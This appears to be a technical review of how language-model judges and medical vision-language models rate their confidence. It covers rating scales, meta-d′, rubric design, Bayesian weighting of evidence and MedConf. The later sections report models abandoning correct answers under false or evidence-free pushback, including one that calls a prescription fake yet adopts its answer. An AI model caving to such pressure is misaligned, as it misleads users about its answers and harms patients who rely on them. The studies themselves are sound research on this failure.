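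### Meta-d′ and the results by scale

To compare scales, Dai and Wang used meta-d′. It comes from signal detection theory, where $d'$ measures how well an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart, such as scans with and without a nodule. If $H$ is the share of nodule scans that the observer calls positive, $F$ is the share of normal scans called positive, and $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, then

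$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Meta-d′ extends $d'$ to confidence ratings. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, define it as the $d'$ at which an ideal observer's confidence ratings would separate right from wrong answers as well as the actual ratings do. It is easier to tell whether an answer is right when the task is easy, so they recommend dividing meta-d′ by $d'$. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost in the confidence rating.

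The table shows Dai and Wang's averages. The ECE column covers the six main models, and the meta-d′ columns also include a seventh, Llama-3-8B.

| Scale | Meta-d′ | Meta-d′ / d′ | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The 0–20 scale had the highest meta-d′ and ratio for every model, and the 0–5 scale had the lowest. Answer accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so the scale affected the ratings rather than the answers.

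Using a 0–20 scale instead of 0–100 raised the ratio modestly, by 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 for the other models. On MMLU, the gains for GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick stayed the same at three levels of output randomness.

The shorter scale probably helps because it keeps the model from defaulting to 90, 95 or 100. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's ratings rose from 1.48 bits on the 0 to 100 scale to 2.85 bits on the 0 to 20 scale, which is equivalent to using about seven points equally often. Finer resolution can't explain the gain, because the 21 points from 0 to 20 correspond exactly to the multiples of five from 0 to 100, and 89% to 97% of the ratings on the longer scale were already multiples of five.

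### Shifted and irregular ranges

Dai and Wang also raised the bottom of the scale while keeping the top at 100. Starting at 20 made little difference, but starting at 60 worsened every model's results, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The models didn't spread their ratings over the new range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3.1% of the range from 60 to 100, a little over one point.

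Unusual ranges such as 0–73 and 14–86 lowered the ratio by 0.06 to 0.10, and most ratings were still multiples of five. With the range 3–38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of ratings fell clearly outside the range. Even replacing 100 with 97 as the top of the scale lowered the ratio by 0.02 for each of the six models. These results support starting the scale at 0 or 1 and ending it at a familiar number.

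### How much of the coarse scale's poor result comes from the cut-off?

Before computing meta-d′, Dai and Wang rescaled every rating to the range from 0 to 1 and classified it as high or low confidence. They used two cut-offs, 0.9 and 0.95, but their tables don't specify which one the figures belong to. The cut-off affects the scales very differently:

| Scale | Ratings above 0.9 | Ratings above 0.95 |
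|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

On the 0–5 scale, a 4 counts as low confidence, the same as a 0, so the calculation ignores any differences among ratings from 0 to 4. On the longer scales, GPT-5.2's most common rating, 95, counts as high confidence under one cut-off and low under the other. The cut-off may also partly explain why results are worse when the scale starts at 60, since a 95 on a 60–100 scale becomes 0.875 after rescaling, which is below both cut-offs.

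This matters more because the formula Dai and Wang print for meta-d′ depends on the cut-off. The formula is $z(H_2) - z(F_2)$, where $H_2$ is the share of correct answers with high confidence and $F_2$ is the share of incorrect answers with high confidence. Fleming and Lau call this quantity type 2 $d'$ and advise against it, because it makes a false assumption about how confidence is distributed and changes with the overall level of confidence.

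In the worked example with 100 answers, the invented judge gave a 5 to 32 of 60 correct answers and to 8 of 40 incorrect ones. If only a 5 counts as high confidence, the formula gives $z(0.533) - z(0.2) = 0.93$. If 3, 4 and 5 all count, it gives $z(0.917) - z(0.625) = 1.06$. Changing the cut-off therefore raises the score by 15%, although the ratings are the same. In Dai and Wang's averages, the 0–100 scale scores 13% higher than the 0–5 scale, and the 0–20 scale scores 19% higher. The cut-off could plausibly account for a large part of these gaps, though an invented example can't prove that it caused them.

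The high-or-low cut-off doesn't seem to explain everything, because 0–5 was also the worst scale for all six models on ECE, which needs no cut-off. Some of the ECE result comes from rounding, though. A model that would rate an answer at 95% has to choose between 4 and 5, which become 0.8 and 1, while on the 0–20 scale it can give a 19. Rounding is a drawback if a program reads the scores as probabilities, but it doesn't show that a 0–5 scale ranks answers badly. AUROC would be much better evidence of how well each scale ranks answers, but Dai and Wang report it only for 0–100.

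The calibration advantage of the 0–20 scale over the 0–100 scale also depends on how confidence scores are grouped. Switching from groups of equal width to groups of equal size reduced the advantage from 0.028 to 0.003 for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, and from 0.033 to 0.003 for LLaMA-4-Maverick.

Another reason to be cautious about the ratios is that Dai and Wang calculate $d'$, as well as meta-d′, from the confidence ratings, because a math problem does not have two kinds of stimulus to tell apart. Dividing LLaMA-4-Maverick's meta-d′ by its ratio implies a $d'$ of about 1.8 on the 0–5 scale and 2.0 on the 0–100 scale, although $d'$ is supposed to reflect the task and accuracy barely changed. Overall, there is decent evidence that 0–20 is somewhat better than 0–100, at least for self-ratings on text, but the evidence that six points are too few is weaker than it looks in the table.

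### Agreement with human graders

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared how six language models and twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six text datasets, and the tasks included rating the similarity of two sentences and grading summaries, toxicity and the truthfulness of answers.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, which shows how closely raters agree on the actual scores. An ordinary correlation only requires scores to rise and fall together. The version for a single rater is the share of all the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the items:

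$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{items}}}{V_{\text{items}} + V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance that comes from some raters giving higher scores than others, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance. Suppose a person gives three answers scores of 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is lower because it counts the judge's extra point as disagreement. The variance between items is 1, the variance between the two raters' averages (3 and 4) is 0.5, and no other variance remains, so the intraclass correlation is $1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67$.

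Li and colleagues averaged the human scores for each item, averaged the model scores, and compared the two averages:

| Scale | Intraclass correlation, humans and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Average agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but its lead over 0–100 is tiny for a sample of 150 items, and the table has no confidence intervals. The 0–5 scale came first on four of the six datasets, and its advantage over 0–100 varied by judge. Agreement was clearly higher on 0–5 only for DeepSeek (0.696 against 0.624), and slightly higher for Qwen and GPT-4o. The two scales tied for Llama, while 0–5 was slightly lower for Gemini and clearly lower for Mistral (0.596 against 0.643). The difference between 0–5 and 0–10 was more consistent, with lower agreement on 0–10 for all six judges.

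Agreement with humans depended more on the task than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.565 for truthfulness, the task closest to judging whether an answer is correct. The scale also made a larger difference for truthfulness, where agreement was 0.404 on the 0–10 scale and 0.476 on the 0–100 scale.

Li and colleagues also had each judge score the full datasets on all three scales, then rescaled the scores and measured how well each judge's scores agreed across scales. Agreement was high for moral judgments (0.958 on average) but only 0.740 for open-ended answers, and 0.479 for the smallest judge, Mistral-7B. A threshold therefore doesn't carry over from one scale to another. A system that accepts answers above 3 out of 5 won't necessarily accept the same answers if its designers switch to percentages and set the threshold at 60.

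### Why the two results don't conflict

| | Dai and Wang | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the number rates | The model's own answer | A text or answer supplied to the judge |
| What a good rating does | Separates right answers from wrong ones | Matches the average human grade |
| Scores allowed on 0–5 | Six whole numbers | Fractions too |
| Best scale | 0–20 | 0–5 |
| Worst scale | 0–5 | 0–10 |

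A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. The judge that is always one point too generous loses a third of its intraclass correlation, but its AUROC doesn't change, because the scores stay in the same order. Conversely, a judge could closely match human grades for helpfulness and still give a fluent mistake a high grade, if the human graders did too.

The two 0–5 scales also differ. Li and colleagues' prompt for open-ended answers let the judge use one decimal place, which gives 51 possible scores. Their study therefore tested the range of the numbers but hardly tested how many points a scale should have, so it does not contradict the idea that six whole numbers are too coarse.

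Dai and Wang's question is the relevant one for a confidence rating, while Li and colleagues' results are more useful for grading partly correct answers against an expert's standard.

### What radiology learned from human readers

Radiologists have argued for decades about which rating scale to use, because readers in studies of diagnostic accuracy often rate their confidence that a scan shows disease. The usual statistic is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here measures how well the ratings separate diseased from healthy cases, rather than correct from incorrect answers.

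*Optimal use of rating scales in ROC analysis* (Dawood, Todd-Pokropek and colleagues, 1990) described a problem with short scales. Readers given five categories, from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", put many cases in the two extreme categories and few in the middle. Letting readers use a mouse to pick a point on a continuous line helped with the analysis.

However, the longer scale didn't make readers measurably more accurate. *Quasi continuous and discrete confidence rating scales for observer performance studies* describes a 1992 experiment by Rockette, Gur and Metz in which readers used both a five-point and a 100-point scale. The areas under the curve did not differ significantly. Rockette and colleagues still preferred the 100-point scale because it avoided data that the curve-fitting software couldn't handle.

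The same article also simulates shorter scales by merging radiologists' ratings from 0 to 100 of how likely breast masses were to be malignant into fewer categories. For readers working without computer assistance, the average area was 0.787 with 101 points, 0.787 with 21, 0.786 with 11 and 0.787 with 6. This shows that six points can preserve nearly all the ranking information in a 101-point rating, although merging finished ratings isn't the same as asking readers to use a shorter scale.

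This works only if the categories divide the ratings that readers give. One mapping followed the categories of BI-RADS, the standard American system for mammography reports, and put every rating from 3 to 94 into a single category. The curve-fitting then failed for two of the ten radiologists. Splitting that category into three fixed the problem, and the radiologists' average area under the curve with computer assistance was 0.843, the same as on the full scale. If a language model rates two thirds of its answers 100, those answers crowd into the top category, and adding points to the scale doesn't separate them.

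*Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm*, from an online textbook on such studies, argues for short scales and recommends six points. It cites work suggesting that cooperative readers given a long scale really use only a few values, such as 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, then add some noise to look more precise. The recommendation also rests partly on experiments in which listeners could reliably identify only about five or six musical pitches. The author found no study in medical imaging of how many levels a reader can tell apart. Limits on human hearing are also a weak guide to language models, and Dai and Wang's best scale had 21 points. But human readers and language models seem to cluster on round numbers in much the same way.

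The chapter also warns that ratings are ordered labels, so the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5, and two readers may mean different things by a 4. The same applies to model judges. Averaging scores from different judges, or comparing their mean scores, assumes that the steps are equal and that the judges use the scale in the same way.

### What the wording of a rubric has to settle

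Wang and colleagues' rubric for AMANDA has the ambiguity described earlier, with a 1 meaning "completely uncertain" in the instruction and largely incorrect in the guidance. The other points have problems as well:

- A 4 covers an answer with "minor issues or slight uncertainty". An answer can have a small flaw that the judge is sure about, or no visible flaw and some remaining doubt. The score doesn't distinguish the two.
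- A 3 is for an answer that is "generally acceptable". An answer of "yes" to a yes/no question is right or wrong, so it's unclear what acceptable would mean.
- A 5 requires consistency with all the information provided, but the same prompt warns that the caption may be false. Read literally, a correct answer that contradicts a false caption can't get a 5.

It isn't known how much these flaws harm AMANDA's performance. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which minor changes to the set-up altered judges' scores, but neither they nor Dai and Wang varied the descriptions of the middle points. In the closest test, Dai and Wang ran GPT-5.2 on MMLU with the labels swapped, so that the lowest number meant certainty. The ratio of meta-d′ to $d'$ fell by only 0.03 on both the 0–20 and 0–100 scales. Assuming they flipped the scores back before the analysis, the model was following the labels and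 not simply producing high numbers. However, the test covered only one model and one dataset, and swapping two clear labels is a much simpler change than rewording five vague ones.

Experience with human readers suggests that defining scores in writing doesn't guarantee that everyone will use them the same way. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) analyzes a study in which ten radiologists looked for polyps in CT scans of the colon. Their instructions were to give scores of 25 and above to polyps they were confident about, and 1 to 24 to findings that were more likely something else. The radiologists rarely scored the doubtful findings, and each used the scores differently.

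A clearer rubric for a confidence rating would define one event and give its probability at each score. The version below is an untested illustration. It would define a correct answer as one that a radiologist who saw the image would mark as right, count partly right answers as incorrect, and exclude style and level of detail from the score. The judge would then choose the row with the closest probability.

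| Score | Chance that the answer is correct | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Probably wrong |
| 2 | 50% | As likely to be wrong as right |
| 3 | 75% | Probably right, with real doubt |
| 4 | 90% | Very likely right, but about one such answer in ten would be wrong |
| 5 | 98% | Almost certainly right; about one such answer in fifty would be wrong |

The probabilities are unevenly spaced because the models in Dai and Wang's study tended to give ratings of 90%, 95% and 100%, and five equal bands would turn all of these into a 5. This version has three points for answers that are more likely right than wrong.

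It also separates the two meanings of AMANDA's 1. On a yes/no question, a judge that can't tell whether the answer is right should give a 2, and should give a 1 only when there is reason to think the answer is wrong. On a question with five options, a pure guess has a 20% chance of being right, so a judge that can't tell should give a 1. The rubric has to state this, or the judge may treat 2 as the score for complete uncertainty on every question.

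An alternative that needs no percentages is the two-question method that *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm* recommends for radiologists. Readers first decide whether the case shows disease, then rate their confidence in that decision as low, medium or high. A judge would instead decide whether the answer is correct, then rate its confidence in the same way. "No" with high, medium and low confidence would become 1, 2 and 3, and "yes" with low, medium and high confidence would become 4, 5 and 6. Scores near the middle would mean that the judge is unsure, and a 1 would mean that it is sure the answer is wrong. The author estimates that a radiologist who sees the same difficult case twice is about equally likely to give it a 3 or a 4. On this scale, that one-point change reverses the verdict, so a program that acts only on the yes or no would treat the same answer differently from one run to the next.

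## How should contradictory and missing evidence change the score?

Even when each score is clearly defined, a judge has to decide how far a piece of evidence should raise or lower the score. AMANDA's prompt doesn't specify this. Probability theory gives a more exact rule, which bases the change on how likely the evidence would be if the answer were right, compared with how likely it would be if the answer were wrong.

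### A reliable and an unreliable contradiction

Let $E$ be a finding that contradicts the answer. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the answer is right (the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong) after the judge has read $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid E)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{right})}{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}$$

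The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The further it falls below 1, the more the finding should lower the score.

In an invented example, the answer is that the mediastinum has not shifted, and the judge's confidence is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The judge then reads that the windpipe is pushed to the right. The effect depends on who wrote this:

| Source of the statement | Chance of the statement if the answer is right | Chance if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
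|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report on the same X-ray | 5% | 80% | 0.06 | 20% |
| Automatically generated caption | 30% | 45% | 0.67 | 73% |

Although the wording is the same in both cases, the caption is weak evidence because this caption generator describes a displaced windpipe nearly as often when the windpipe is in its normal position as when it is displaced. On the illustrative five-point rubric above, the radiologist's report would lower the answer's score from 3 to 1, and the caption would leave it at 3.

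The judge also must not count one source several times. If the caption made the same claim in three sentences and the judge treated each as new evidence, its confidence would fall to 54% instead of 73%. AMANDA's judge faced this problem in the mediastinum case, where all three follow-up replies came from one vision-language model. Such replies can also be weak evidence, because a reply that agrees with whatever the question suggests has a likelihood ratio near 1. *EchoBench* (2025) tested how readily medical models go along with users. It found that LLaVA-Med v1.5, which AMANDA can use to answer its sub-questions, followed misleading cues in more than 95% of cases.

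The formula also covers missing evidence, with $E$ as the absence of a finding. Suppose the answer is that the mediastinum has shifted, again with 80% confidence, and the text doesn't mention a displaced windpipe. If a radiologist's report would mention one in 90% of real shifts and 5% of other cases, its absence has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, and confidence should fall to 30%. If a caption would mention one in only 10% of real shifts and 5% of other cases, confidence should barely move, to 79%. When nobody has examined the patient or asked the question, the absence of a finding isn't evidence either way, so the score stays the same.

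### MedConf, a check of each expected finding

Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, present MedConf, a method that separates missing evidence from contradictory evidence. It works on text, such as a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and has no image input. It has five steps:

1. A language model reads the patient's information and makes a diagnosis.
2. The system searches PubMed, StatPearls, medical textbooks and Wikipedia for the name of the diagnosis and keeps the 15 best-matching passages.
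3. The model turns the passages into a list of criteria for the diagnosis. Each criterion has a level of importance: strong (a core criterion), moderate or weak.
4. The model compares each criterion with the patient's information and labels it supported, missing or contradicted. For supported and contradicted criteria, it quotes the relevant statement.
5. The model gives its reasons and then a score from 0 to 100.

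Ren and colleagues describe the last step as weighted integration, but it uses no formula. The prompt asks the model to list the criteria by label and importance, and the model then chooses the score.

Their example is a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The model's diagnosis is appendicitis, and it labels the criteria as follows:

| Criterion | Importance | Label |
|---|---|---|
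| Pain in the lower right abdomen | Strong | Missing |
| Nausea and vomiting | Strong | Supported |
| Tenderness or guarding on examination | Strong | Missing |
| Fever | Moderate | Supported |
| High white blood cell count | Moderate | Missing |
| Ultrasound or CT to confirm the diagnosis | Moderate | Missing |
| Earlier episodes of abdominal pain | Weak | Missing |
| Use of a clinical scoring system | Weak | Missing |

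The score is 30, but other methods gave much higher confidence in the same diagnosis. The average token probability was 76%, and 10 of 15 repeated answers (67%) were appendicitis. When the model reasoned step by step and then rated the answer, it gave a 60, although it described this as its "uncertainty".

A low score seems right for such common symptoms. In another illustration, Ren and colleagues give a patient the same three symptoms, and further questions reveal diarrhea and two sick relatives, which point to gastroenteritis. But nothing in the appendicitis example contradicts the diagnosis, so the score of 30 depends only on the balance between supported and missing criteria. The check is also limited by the quality of its list of criteria, and some of the missing ones are irrelevant. Whether a doctor has ordered a scan or filled in a scoring system doesn't affect whether the patient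 has appendicitis.

### How well MedConf's scores rank diagnoses

Ren and colleagues tested MedConf with Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 on 171 synthetic cases from DDXPlus, 231 doctor-patient dialogues from MediTOD and 181 exam questions from MedQA with the answer options removed. They revealed each case in six stages, from a single sentence or exchange to the full information, and asked for a diagnosis and a score at every stage.

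| Model and dataset | AUROC of MedConf | AUROC of the best listed rival | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, DDXPlus | 0.722 | 0.670 | Stated confidence |
| Llama-3.1, MediTOD | 0.687 | 0.636 | Stated confidence |
| Llama-3.1, MedQA | 0.796 | 0.766 | Token entropy |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | 0.795 | 0.682 | Stated confidence |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | 0.672 | 0.628 | Stated confidence |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.690 | 0.667 | Agreement among repeated answers |

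MedConf scored highest in every comparison, usually by about 0.05 or less. The methods listed for comparison may not be the strongest of the 27 in the study. Ren and colleagues say average token probability has excellent discrimination for Llama-3.1 on DDXPlus, but the token-based method in their table is a different one, with an AUROC of only 0.593.

They also report correlations of 0.936 to 0.989 between confidence and accuracy, which are less impressive than they sound. Each is calculated from six points, one for each amount of information. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line as the models received more information, so a count of the patient's sentences would probably correlate well with accuracy too. Correlation also doesn't measure calibration, because halving every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

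To test the effect of irrelevant text, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase one or two exchanges from each DDXPlus dialogue and added the paraphrases to the input. MedConf's scores for the same case varied by 12% of their mean, compared with 15% for average token probability, 24% for agreement among repeated answers and 48% for plain stated confidence. This is decent evidence that MedConf is less likely than the other methods to count the same statement twice. The test didn't include unrelated facts, such as an old knee injury, or false ones.

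The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, used Llama-3.1 on DDXPlus:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.772 |
| Without the structured format | 0.688 |
| Without retrieved passages | 0.670 |
| With retrieved passages but no list of criteria | 0.657 |
| Without importance levels | 0.639 |

The main comparison gives the full method an AUROC of 0.722 for the same model and dataset, and Ren and colleagues don't explain the difference. Measured from 0.722, the losses shrink from 0.084–0.133 to 0.034–0.083. Every part still seems to help, but the two lowest-scoring versions scored below the 0.670 obtained by asking the model for its confidence. Retrieved passages alone therefore don't seem to improve a score.

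No ablation removes only the "contradicted" label. The six stages of information mostly test how MedConf responds to missing evidence, so the results could look much the same even if it handled contradictions badly.

### Confidence across different states of evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, study missing evidence more directly. They call the evidence available at a given point an evidence state, and measure how often a model answers correctly from each state of the same case. They define good confidence as confidence that is calibrated and that changes by as much as the success rate when the evidence changes.

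Calibration alone doesn't guarantee the second property. Suppose a model diagnoses a case correctly 20% of the time from the history and 100% of the time once it has a biopsy result. A confidence of 60% in both states is right on average, but it is useless for deciding whether to order the biopsy. For a case with $m$ evidence states, where $c_s$ is the confidence in state $s$, $p_s$ is the success rate, and bars mark averages over the states, the squared error splits into two parts:

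$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_s (c_s - p_s)^2 = (\bar{c} - \bar{p})^2 + \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{s,t}\big[(c_t - c_s) - (p_t - p_s)\big]^2$$

The first part is the error in the average confidence for the case, and the second is the error in how confidence changes between states. In the biopsy example, the first is 0 and the second is 0.16.

Li, Shung and Stadie ask the model, before it answers, to choose between A (the information is sufficient) and S (seek more). The confidence score is the probability of A relative to that of S. Their method, SuffiCE, samples ten answers for each evidence state and fine-tunes the model until this probability matches the share of those answers that were correct. The clinical tests used emergency admissions from the MIMIC hospital database, each with one of four abdominal diseases, and exam-style cases from MedQA. The model received imaging results as text.

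Before training, the models often treated more evidence as better evidence. This was clearest on questions that require three Wikipedia paragraphs in sequence. With the first two paragraphs, Qwen3.5-9B had a confidence of 0.71, but its success rate was 0.06. After training, its confidence was 0.16. A MedQA case of Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that a biopsy can confirm, shows the same model in a clinical setting:

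| Evidence | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The trained model still overrates the history alone, but it waits for the biopsy before becoming confident.

Before training, changes in Qwen3.8-27B's stated probability of success correlated only weakly with changes in its success rate (0.22 on the hospital cases and 0.36 on MedQA). Training raised the correlations to 0.45 and 0.49, which are still modest, and raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.86 on the hospital cases and from 0.77 to 0.83 on MedQA. Training on one dataset didn't calibrate the model for another. After training on MedQA, Qwen3.5-9B ranked the hospital cases better, but its Brier score on them worsened from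 0.124 to 0.167.

These experiments add or withhold genuine evidence but never introduce a false report. The confidence also refers to the model's chance of success before it answers, whereas a judge has to rate one particular answer.

### When the text contradicts a correct answer

Several experiments from 2026 tested medical models with false or conflicting text. Nearly all measured whether the answer changed rather than how far confidence fell, so they provide only indirect evidence about scoring.

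Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models whether chest X-rays were normal or abnormal. When they replaced the accompanying clinical text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18.

This apparent overreaction to the text is defensible for a model that reads images so poorly, provided its confidence drops by about 20 points when text and image conflict. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from text alone and 67% of the time from the image alone. If the two kinds of error were independent and equally common for normal and abnormal cases, Bayes' rule would favor the text in a conflict, with a confidence of about 71%, compared with about 91% when text and image agree. The study doesn't report whether the model's confidence dropped by this much.

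Unrelated reports are a cleaner test because they should have no effect. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five earlier, unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray. GPT-5's accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.84, while MedGemma 1.5's fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, had a radiologist rewrite the text for 240 chest X-rays so that it suggested a specific wrong finding. Ten models also answered from the image alone. On average, a misleading reason for the examination changed 46% of the answers a model had got right from the image, a misleading earlier report changed 61% and a misleading preliminary note changed 78%. About three quarters of the changed answers matched the suggested finding. However, genuine text also changed many correct answers, including 31% for the true reason for the examination. The models' accuracy from the image alone was only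 8% to 36% with 12 options, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses that deserved little confidence.

A user's objection is another kind of contradiction. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) disputed models' correct answers to yes/no questions from VQA-RAD for up to ten turns, sometimes with a crude fake prescription that stated the opposite answer. Four open models abandoned 80% of their correct answers. The prescription raised the rate of abandonment for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 46% to 90% in one version of the dialogue, but lowered it for Qwen3-VL-8B from 78% to 51% in another, perhaps because the suspicious document made the model rely more on the scan.

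The models often identified the prescription as poor evidence but adopted its answer anyway. In 915 conversations, a model rejected the prescription while still giving the correct answer, but in 40% of these it later switched to the prescription's answer. In one reply, Qwen3-VL-8B called the prescription's diagnosis a fictional placeholder, wrote that the scan clearly showed both kidneys, and still switched to the prescription's answer, "No". This matters for MedConf's design because a model may label a contradiction correctly but still fail to give it the right weight in the score.

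### Too much change and too little

The best measurement of overreaction comes from text questions outside medicine. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compares how much a language model's confidence changes after advice with how much it should change under Bayes' rule. Confidence changed 2.58 times as much as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.10 times as much after supporting advice. The model could not see its first answer in this condition, because seeing it biases a model towards keeping it. A self-rating can therefore change too much or too little after an objection, depending on whether the prompt shows the original answer.

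Models also react to objections that contain no evidence. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested a frontier vision-language model on 60 questions with images from the Italian medical licensing exam. With the real image present, asking the model whether it was sure and telling it to reconsider changed 62.5% of its answers. A false claim that three specialists preferred another option changed 94.4%, always to that option. A large change would have been reasonable if the specialists had been real, but the request to reconsider has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should have changed nothing.

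Judges with a five-point scale have the same weakness, at least on text. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models on tasks such as rating the safety of a reply and counted how often a challenge moved the score by at least two points. On one safety dataset, mild doubt moved 12% of scores that far, a counterargument moved 3%, and a false claim that three reviewers disagreed moved 40%. Across all tasks, the false claim moved 19% to 66% of scores. Judges were likely to be uncertain about the test items, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary cases.

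A confidence score should stay steady when a user questions an answer without giving evidence, but it should fall when the user presents reliable evidence against the answer. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a radiology model, gives an example in which a user asks whether the model is sure about the size of a lung mass. Its confidence, computed from the model's internals, was 0.81 before the question and 0.82 after it. A score that ignored all evidence would have stayed just as steady, so a useful test would also include a reliable report of a different size, which should lower the score. Missing evidence can even raise confidence when it should lower it. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), MedGemma's confidence in its chosen answer rose from 57 to 95 when the mammogram was blank or absent.

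*To Agree or To Be Right?* (2026) proposes a measure that weights each abandoned answer by the model's initial confidence in it, so giving up a confident answer counts for more. The measure doesn't capture how far the model's confidence fell.

### One general instruction or a check of each finding

The simplest remedy is to add one instruction to the prompt, as AMANDA does for contradictions. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) describes a blunter version, which tells the model "I don't think your answer is right" before asking for its confidence. This might improve calibration by lowering scores that are too high, but the sentence is the same for right and wrong answers, so any improvement in ranking would have to come from the model checking its answer again.

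General instructions can help, but their effects are hard to predict. In a pilot, Lee and colleagues report that misleading text changed fewer of GPT-5.5's answers when a prompt warned it about possible conflicts. Ahmed and colleagues added a statement that all documents were synthetic and that no real patient was involved. This reduced how often Qwen3-VL-8B gave in to one set of purely verbal objections from 78% to 47%. With the fake prescription, the same statement raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 89% to nearly 100% in one version of the dialogue.

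An itemized check like MedConf's takes more computation, since it needs a search and several model calls, but it shows the reasons for a score. In the mediastinum case, such a check might list the position of the windpipe, the position of the heart and a cause for the shift. For the first answer, that the midline had shifted, it would label the first two items "missing" based on the caption. After the follow-up questions, it would label them "contradicted". These labels would indicate whether the system should look for more evidence or change the answer, which AMANDA's score of 1 for the first answer didn't.

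None of these studies compares the two approaches on the same answers with the same contradictions. The closest evidence is that MedConf outperformed plain stated confidence, but the plain method included no instruction about contradictions. MedConf also has no field for how reliable a statement is, which the Bayes calculation shows can matter more than how the statement is worded. A better version would record the source of each finding, group findings from the same source, and have the model estimate how often that source would make the statement if the answer were right and if it were wrong. A program could then combine the ratios of these frequencies, so that the final score would reflect every contradiction the model had identified. This design is untested, and its results would depend on the model's frequency estimates, which may be no better calibrated than its stated confidence.

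## Does the rating depend on what the image shows?

A rater can weigh text evidence perfectly and still ignore the image. Researchers test for this by keeping the question the same and removing, blanking, damaging or swapping the image. A score that stays the same when the correct answer changes carries no information about the individual patient, even if it does well on a benchmark.

### High scores without visual support

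Models can often guess the answer from the question alone. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) tested four models after replacing each image with a very similar one. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The models may use medical images more than this small drop suggests, because two very similar X-rays often have the same correct answer.

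Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, use a measure called PHI for how much a question gives away:

$$\mathrm{PHI} = \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a \mid q_0)$$

Here $a$ is the correct answer, $q$ is the real question and $q_0$ is the uninformative question "What is the answer?" The model gets no image in either case. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 80% with the real question and 50% with the uninformative one, PHI is $\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. On the yes/no questions in VQA-RAD, PHI predicted whether MedGemma, given the image, would answer both correctly and with high confidence, with an AUROC of 0.677.

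A model can also often be right without the image by guessing that a common finding is present. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight open systems yes/no questions about chest X-rays. One of them, a text-only version of MedGemma, received no image and answered yes to 93% of the questions about whether a finding was present. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, but only 46.4% on another 1,400 where the correct answer was yes slightly less than half the time.

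A text-only model can get an AUROC above 0.5 solely from differences between questions. Across all the questions, the probability that the model gave to "yes" separated those with the answer yes from the rest with an AUROC of 0.588. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only X-rays with the same question, the AUROC was necessarily 0.50, because the model's input was identical for each patient.

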